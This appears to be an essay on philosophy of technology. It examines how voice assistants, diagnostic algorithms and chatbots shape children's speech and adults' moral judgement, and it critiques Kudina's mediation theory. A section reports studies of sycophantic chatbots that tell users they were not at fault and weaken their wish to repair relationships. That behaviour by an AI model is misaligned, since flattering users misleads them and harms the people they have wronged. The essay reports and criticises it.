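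Parents' worries had already led Google and Amazon to add features that thank or compliment children who ask politely. In *If You Ask Nicely*, Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues (2018) tried a harsher method on 20 adults in the laboratory. Their fictional assistant, Eliza, refused impolite requests. Participants then said "please" significantly more often, but many of them later denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness, or criticised her attitude. The experiment did not test whether they were more polite to people afterwards.

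### The "bungo" experiment

The best evidence on children comes from *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021). In this laboratory study, 22 children aged five to ten each talked to an animated agent on a tablet, while a researcher elsewhere secretly controlled what it said. The agent told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Later its speech slowed to about a fifth of the normal rate. Fourteen children said "bungo" the first time this happened, and the other eight learned to do so after one to three reminders.

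Each child then talked to a second agent, to a parent and to a researcher the child did not know. All three slowed down at some point, and none mentioned the word. The parents also repeated the test at home and emailed the results.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |
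| Researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |

The totals differ because three parents did not slow their speech in time during the laboratory session, and not every family tried the test at home.

The children said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the agents, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully, and parents described it as an inside joke. Six children remarked that their parent was behaving strangely or like a robot. One of them disliked this so much that she looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?" With the researcher, most of the children waited patiently through extremely slow questions, though some grinned at their parents. Only two of those who had said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher.

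Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children quickly learn a routine from an agent but are selective about when they use it. The results support this, but the researcher was conducting an interview, where a child may feel less free to interrupt than in a chat with a parent.

The experiment tests whether a speech routine carries over from devices to people. It does not test courtesy, and there are several reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from one to the other:

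- The agent openly taught the children to add a word, and the word worked at once. The worry about Alexa is that children will gradually drop "please" without anyone teaching them to.
- "Bungo" was new to the children, which let the researchers be sure where they had learned it. It therefore did not have to compete with an existing habit, whereas parents may have spent years teaching a child to say "please".
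- The children took part in a single session, while a family may talk to its smart speaker every day for years.
- No child talked to another child. The boy in Kudina's story was rude in a sandbox, and children may be more careful with an adult stranger than with their friends.

The last point seems to me the most important design issue, because the experiment leaves out the people a child may be most likely to be rude to.

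The devices have also changed. Assistants built on large language models can follow ordinary conversation, so users have less reason to bark short commands. Critics still see assistants as early signs of simplified ways of speaking, as Habscheid, Hector and colleagues (2025) note in *Voice Assistants in Private Homes*. Burton and Gaskin also expect people to carry over more of their behaviour from devices that seem more human. The older studies therefore give little guidance about the direction of any effect on today's children.

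### Should a device teach manners?

Kudina asks whether parents should delegate teaching politeness to a device, even if it could do the job. She does not give a firm answer, but observes that assistants give parents more to supervise and also make it tempting to hand over some of their other work, such as answering endless questions or telling bedtime stories.

Hiniker and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They suggest that an agent could teach children useful phrases, such as "What I'm hearing you say is...", which parents could then practise with them. They also recommend that designers make it obvious that an agent is not a person, because the children in their study seemed to care about the difference. An assistant that demands courtesy for itself obscures this difference, and many of Eliza's users objected to its demand. Praising a child for saying "please" to a speaker is gentler,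 but the child may still learn the word as a password, much as the children in the laboratory learned "bungo", and not as a way of showing consideration for somebody.

Kudina gave TU Delft a better reason for thanking Alexa. She said it might make sense even though Alexa does not care, because users direct the politeness at themselves. On this view, being polite to a device is a way to keep up one's own good habits. Parents can teach this by example, and the boy at the dinner table was already copying his father.

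### Does the lemniscate predict anything?

It is hard to think of a result in the "bungo" experiment that would have counted against Kudina's model. If the children had said the word to everyone, she could have concluded that the agent had reshaped their idea of conversation, and if they had said it only to the agents, she could have pointed to their upbringing. Their actual behavior fits her emphasis on the social setting. The lemniscate accommodates all three outcomes because it includes three influences on interpretation without specifying how strong each is or when it will prevail.

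Appropriation is a similarly broad concept. Kudina writes that in the broad sense it "never fails", since a person who decides against a technology has also made sense of it. This definition is reasonable, but it does not help predict who will use a speaker, who will unplug it and who will put a cap on it.

More specific explanations give better predictions. If Burton is right that people are rude to assistants because rudeness has no consequences, then an assistant that refuses rude requests should be treated more politely, as Eliza was. Hiniker and colleagues cite research in which even two-year-olds adjust their speech to suit a parent or a stranger. That research gives a reason to expect the gap between the parent and the researcher, although before the experiment they thought the theory was consistent with either result.

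Kudina claims, more modestly, that the lemniscate can suggest "areas of moral attention" for designers and users. It works as a checklist. A researcher who considered only the child and the device might have stopped at the second agent and concluded that children repeat whatever an agent teaches them. The more interesting finding came from changing the social setting. But Hiniker and colleagues drew that design from research on language and child development, without using Kudina's model.

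Kudina has made one claim definite enough to test. She told TU Delft that people can generally tell which way of speaking suits which context, but that the commanding style they use with assistants still seeps into everyday life. She added that the meaning of "appropriate communication" might itself evolve. Researchers could test this by following families from before they buy an assistant until some years afterwards, recording how the children talk to siblings and friends, and asking them what they consider rude. If the children became curter but still thought curtness rude, only their behaviour would have changed, not the value. If they no longer thought it rude, Kudina would have much stronger evidence of value change than any of her interviews provide.

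## Medical algorithms and chatbots as influences on moral judgment

The voice assistants that Kudina studied mostly carried out commands, but other AI systems give advice. A hospital program may tell a doctor that a mole is probably cancerous, and a chatbot may tell a man that he owes his sister no apology. If Verbeek and Kudina are right, these systems should influence moral judgment more directly than a scanner or a smart speaker does. They are also easier to study, because researchers can vary the advice and compare how people respond.

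### Diagnostic algorithms and good care

Diagnostic algorithms use past cases, such as labelled scans, to learn how to classify new ones. Ethicists mostly ask how often these algorithms err and which patients they harm. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, call these measurable effects hard impacts. They argue that soft impacts, such as changes in who is responsible for a diagnosis or what counts as good care, deserve equal attention.

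De Boer and Kudina give the example of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments. IBM trained it on data from a single New York hospital with generally affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan, where patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, noticed that it favoured American prescribing habits. An engineer would call this a fault in the data, and de Boer and Kudina add that it gives doctors a new duty to know enough about the system to tell when to overrule it. In *Co-designing diagnosis*, Kudina and de Boer also argue that trying to remove bias distracts from how much interpretation diagnosis involves. Like Gadamer, they think prior judgements can help people understand.

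The algorithm's opacity creates a similar problem. People expect a doctor to be able to retrace the reasoning behind a diagnosis. If only the developers understand the algorithm, they can explain it better and doctors can learn more about it. But if nobody can follow its steps, a doctor has to answer for a conclusion she cannot reconstruct. Some defenders of medical AI reply that human doctors are opaque too, and that patients are worse off when hospitals put explanation before accuracy. This is a good argument for using an accurate system, but it leaves open who is responsible when the system is wrong. The legal scholars Jason Chung and Amanda Zink suggest treating the AI as a medical student under a doctor's supervision. They concede that patients almost never sue medical students over a diagnosis, so the doctor would probably still take the blame.

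Patients also acquire duties. The algorithm works with quantifiable data, so a patient who wants her circumstances considered may have to raise them herself. De Boer and Kudina doubt developers' claim that this empowers patients, because many patients already feel that doctors play down their symptoms, and an apparently objective result could make it even harder for them to be heard.

De Boer and Kudina's analysis works best where it resembles Verbeek's account of ultrasound. Once a hospital expects its doctors to consult an algorithm, ignoring the result becomes a choice they may have to defend, much as declining a scan became a choice for parents. The larger claim, that algorithms change what people mean by illness or good care, has less support. De Boer and Kudina draw on published concerns, mostly from doctors and computer scientists, and much of what they describe is prediction. Optimists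 expect algorithms to give doctors more time for patients, while others expect colder care and extra work. Mediation theory draws attention to both possibilities but gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Some of the soft impacts are also fairly easy to measure. De Boer and Kudina worry that doctors will lose skill and come to distrust their own judgement. A hospital could test this by comparing doctors' unaided diagnoses before and after a year with the system.

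### Chatbots and Ihde's relations

A doctor reads the result a classifier returns, which is a hermeneutic relation in Ihde's terms. A chatbot can also produce reasons for the result and respond to objections. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

Philosophers have applied all four of Ihde's relations to chatbots. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, concentrate on the alterity relation, which people also have with cash machines. Ihde's analysis depends on material devices, but OpenAI's ChatGPT ran on laptops and phones that people already owned. The change was in its interface, which imitated an electronic chat, whereas earlier applications continued text the user had begun. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann therefore extend Ihde's account to software interfaces. They argue that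 years of messaging other people have prepared users to chat with a machine, and that users keep habits such as saying thank you even though they know they are not talking to a person.

Ihde asked how a device presents the world. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) extends the scheme by adding that each exchange with a language model also determines what the computer is to its user at that moment, perhaps a calculator or a collaborator.

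Other philosophers go further and reject the assumption that only people interpret. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, writes that AI has put the notion of alterity "under pressure". He describes Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren's proposal to count language models as interpreters in their own right. Gadamer's work suggests that they are not. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports Pinell's argument that these models lack the grounding in the world, genuine understanding, community of speakers and historical tradition that human language involves.

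The point about tradition is the least convincing of the four, since a model trained on human writing passes on much of that tradition even if it has none of its own. In any case, mediation theory does not depend on whether the model understands anything, because people also act on thermometer readings even though a thermometer understands nothing.

A harder problem for Kudina is that chatbots change in response to their users. Kudina (2021), in *Alexa, who am I?*, left open how her figure-eight model, the lemniscate, would handle systems that learn. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, take up the question. They discuss people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, and divide the process into four movements:

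1. The user enjoys the feeling that the system has recognised him.
2. Something in the description jars, and he corrects it. One blogger wrote that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me".
3. He posts the description online, where other people compare it with theirs and joke about it.
4. He forms habits of prompting, while retraining and feedback change the model in turn.

The blog posts and Reddit comments they cite illustrate the first three movements quite well. They offer no comparable evidence for the fourth, the one that would answer the question, because nobody followed a user and a model over time. The description also leaves out the company's role in retraining. A chatbot may adapt to a user within a conversation, but the company retrains it and decides which feedback to use, so a version of the lemniscate for learning systems would have to include the company.

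### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether he may read his teenage daughter's messages. The advice could affect his moral judgment in three ways:

- **A changed verdict.** He had meant to read them and now decides not to.
- **A changed sense of what is relevant.** He begins to weigh her trust in him, which he had not considered.
- **A changed meaning of a value.** He used to think of privacy as protection from strangers, and now thinks that a child can have privacy from her parents.

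Any of these can happen without the others. Kudina's most distinctive claim concerns the meaning of values, but nearly all the experiments measure verdicts.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran an experiment three weeks after ChatGPT's release, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They had asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers both for and against. They then gave Americans one of these answers with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

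The advice shifted verdicts in both versions, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority verdict. The effect was almost as large when the researchers said the advice came from ChatGPT as when they credited it to an unnamed "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who correctly identified both the advice and its source. This may exaggerate the effect, because people who barely read the advice were probably more likely to be excluded.

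The small difference between the two labels also suggests that the arguments influenced participants much more than whether they thought of the adviser as a machine. But the participants only read a transcript and did not have the conversation that Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann consider so important.

Later work confirms that chatbots can change people's moral judgements. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgement of a trolley problem after reading a model's counterargument. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which people gave other people's advice a weight of only 20% to 30%. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is the share of participants who reversed their judgement and the second is how far a typical person moves towards the advice. The experiment also did not include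 counterarguments from people.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what people consider relevant. They instructed one chatbot to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

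The researchers did not simply count verdicts. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act does enough good that a utilitarian would accept it, and in the other ten it does not. Let *U* be the probability that someone decides by consequences, and *D* the probability that she rejects harm on principle when she does not decide by consequences. The standard model then gives:

- Harm that does too little good: P(reject) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
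- Harm that does enough good: P(reject) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, which can then be used to calculate *D*. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its instructions and left the other roughly unchanged. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on *D* and 0.98 on *U* immediately after the discussions, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. The gap on *D* had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining differences are still large for a single session.

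They conclude that people internalised the principles. However, both scores are calculated from verdicts, and the final test used the same dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot. Some participants may simply have remembered what they had decided.

The second study, with 274 Americans and a control group that used no chatbot, is better evidence because participants then rated 11 proposed policies that nobody had discussed with them. The rule-based chatbot raised *D*, and participants with a higher *D* were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. These included abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also harsh interrogation of terrorists, so the chatbot did not simply move people left or right. The consequence-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. These results suggest that a way of weighing reasons can carry over to new questions. They are not conclusive,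 because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the *D* scores, and something else about the conversations could have affected both the scores and the votes.

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

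Participants in two experiments received either flattering advice or advice that disagreed with them more readily. Some imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing, while others spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past. They answered on seven-point scales, and the table shows how the flattered group's answers differed from the other group's.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
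|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Neither comparison included people who received no advice, so part of the difference could come from the franker chatbot making its users more contrite. The researchers measured what people intended to do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

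Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. This fits mediation theory well, since a user who hears only about his own feelings may stop thinking about the other person's. But the finding is about the chatbot's text, so to show that users' sense of what is relevant had changed, researchers would have to ask them which considerations they had weighed.

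None of these experiments tests whether the meaning of a value changed. A man who becomes surer that he was right to shout may understand kindness as he did before and think that his sister provoked him. To test for a change of meaning, researchers could ask people, before and after weeks of chatbot use, which of several briefly described acts count as a lie or an invasion of privacy. Even whether people gradually adopt an adviser's moral outlook is a fairly open question. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, leaves that question to future studies in which people receive advice repeatedly.

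### By what standard?

If chatbots eventually change people's values, it will be hard to say whether the change is an improvement, because the people judging it will hold the new values. Kudina raises this problem in her book.

Her answer draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey. In *Alexa, who am I?*, she treats values as evaluative devices that both guide people's practices and arise from them. In 2022, she and van de Poel developed this into an account of value change. In their view, people carry values over from earlier experience because those values have helped them judge new situations. A technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which the old values no longer give clear guidance. People then inquire into what to do, and may adapt a value or arrive at a new one. The account mainly explains how values change, but it also suggests that a change is good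 if the revised value works better in the situation than the old one did.

Flattering chatbots are a difficult test for this standard. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return for more. If a revised outlook only has to settle the user's own doubts, flattery meets the standard. A pragmatist can reply that proper inquiry covers all the consequences, including those for the sister who never hears from her brother. This reply is good but assumes that her interests count. The pragmatist can therefore judge one value only by holding others fixed for the time being. That is probably enough for most disputes, and it is how people ordinarily argue about morals. It would fail if a technology also weakened the concern for other people that the judgement relies on.

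In another 2022 paper, Philip Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue that technologies disrupt morality partly by creating moral uncertainty, which prompts people to inquire into what is right. One of their cases is brain death. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors no longer knew whether they were treating a living patient.

Their account suggests that the absence of this uncertainty is a warning sign, and the chatbot experiments seem to show influence without it. Most of Krügel's participants thought the advice had made no difference to them, and Cheng's flattered participants became more confident. People who do not notice a change in their judgement have no reason to examine it. Still, uncertainty is at best a sign that people are thinking. They can agonise over a question and reach a bad conclusion, or absorb a good one from their parents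 without ever doubting it.

Verbeek takes a more practical approach, which he calls accompanying technology. He thinks ethicists should work with designers and users to point out how a technology is influencing people and help improve it, because technology has already shaped ethicists and they cannot judge it from outside. De Boer and Kudina propose something similar for hospitals, where doctors, patients and developers would discuss a diagnostic system's effects and decide together which ones they want.

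This could work in a hospital, where the people affected are easy to identify and can notice problems that a developer would miss. It settles who should judge and when, but not what standard they should use. Users invited to help a company design a chatbot might well choose the flattering version. The sister would have to take part in the design as well.

### Companies and political power

Accompanying a technology also requires access to the people who control it. Critics have long complained that postphenomenology examines one user with one device and overlooks power. The philosopher David Kaplan warned in 2009 that it risked being "naïve to power". Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist of technology, has called for more attention to how groups form around technologies.

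Verbeek, following Foucault, replies that power works through mediation itself and not as an external force. Longo and Kudina reply that the lone user is a myth. A language model reproduces the prejudices of the many people whose writing it learned from, and its users discuss the results in public. Longo and Kudina draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that politics takes place where people appear before each other and judge what they see. They conclude that people can judge an algorithm politically without seeing inside it. Gig workers, for instance, have found ways to exploit Uber's surge pricing without access to its code.

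Code alone would tell most people little, and private use does have a public side. But these points do not answer the critics' main complaint, which is about who makes the decisions. Uber's drivers can game the pricing system but do not set it. One Reddit user suspected that ChatGPT gives everyone the same flattering portrait, but could do nothing about it except stop using the product.

Flattery also shows why studying individual users can mislead. Someone whose chatbot agrees with him sees only a sensible and sympathetic reply. Cheng and colleagues detected this flattery by comparing thousands of replies from 11 models with human judgements. They also point out that companies have little reason to correct it, since it keeps people coming back, and that training on users' approval can make it worse. Longo and Kudina recommend auditing models and data alongside studying how people use them,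 but on this evidence the audits deserve more emphasis than their theory gives them.

Lyu and colleagues raise a larger political worry. Their rule-based chatbot seems to have affected views on abortion and gun control without mentioning either policy, because a few researchers had told it how to reason. A company makes a similar choice for millions of users when it decides how its chatbot should handle moral questions.

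De Boer and Kudina acknowledge more openly than most that governments, insurers and large healthcare companies rarely consult doctors or patients before imposing a new system. They argue that people can still learn to use it critically without waiting for this to change. This advice is much more useful to doctors who are free to overrule the algorithm than to those whose employers track how often they do.
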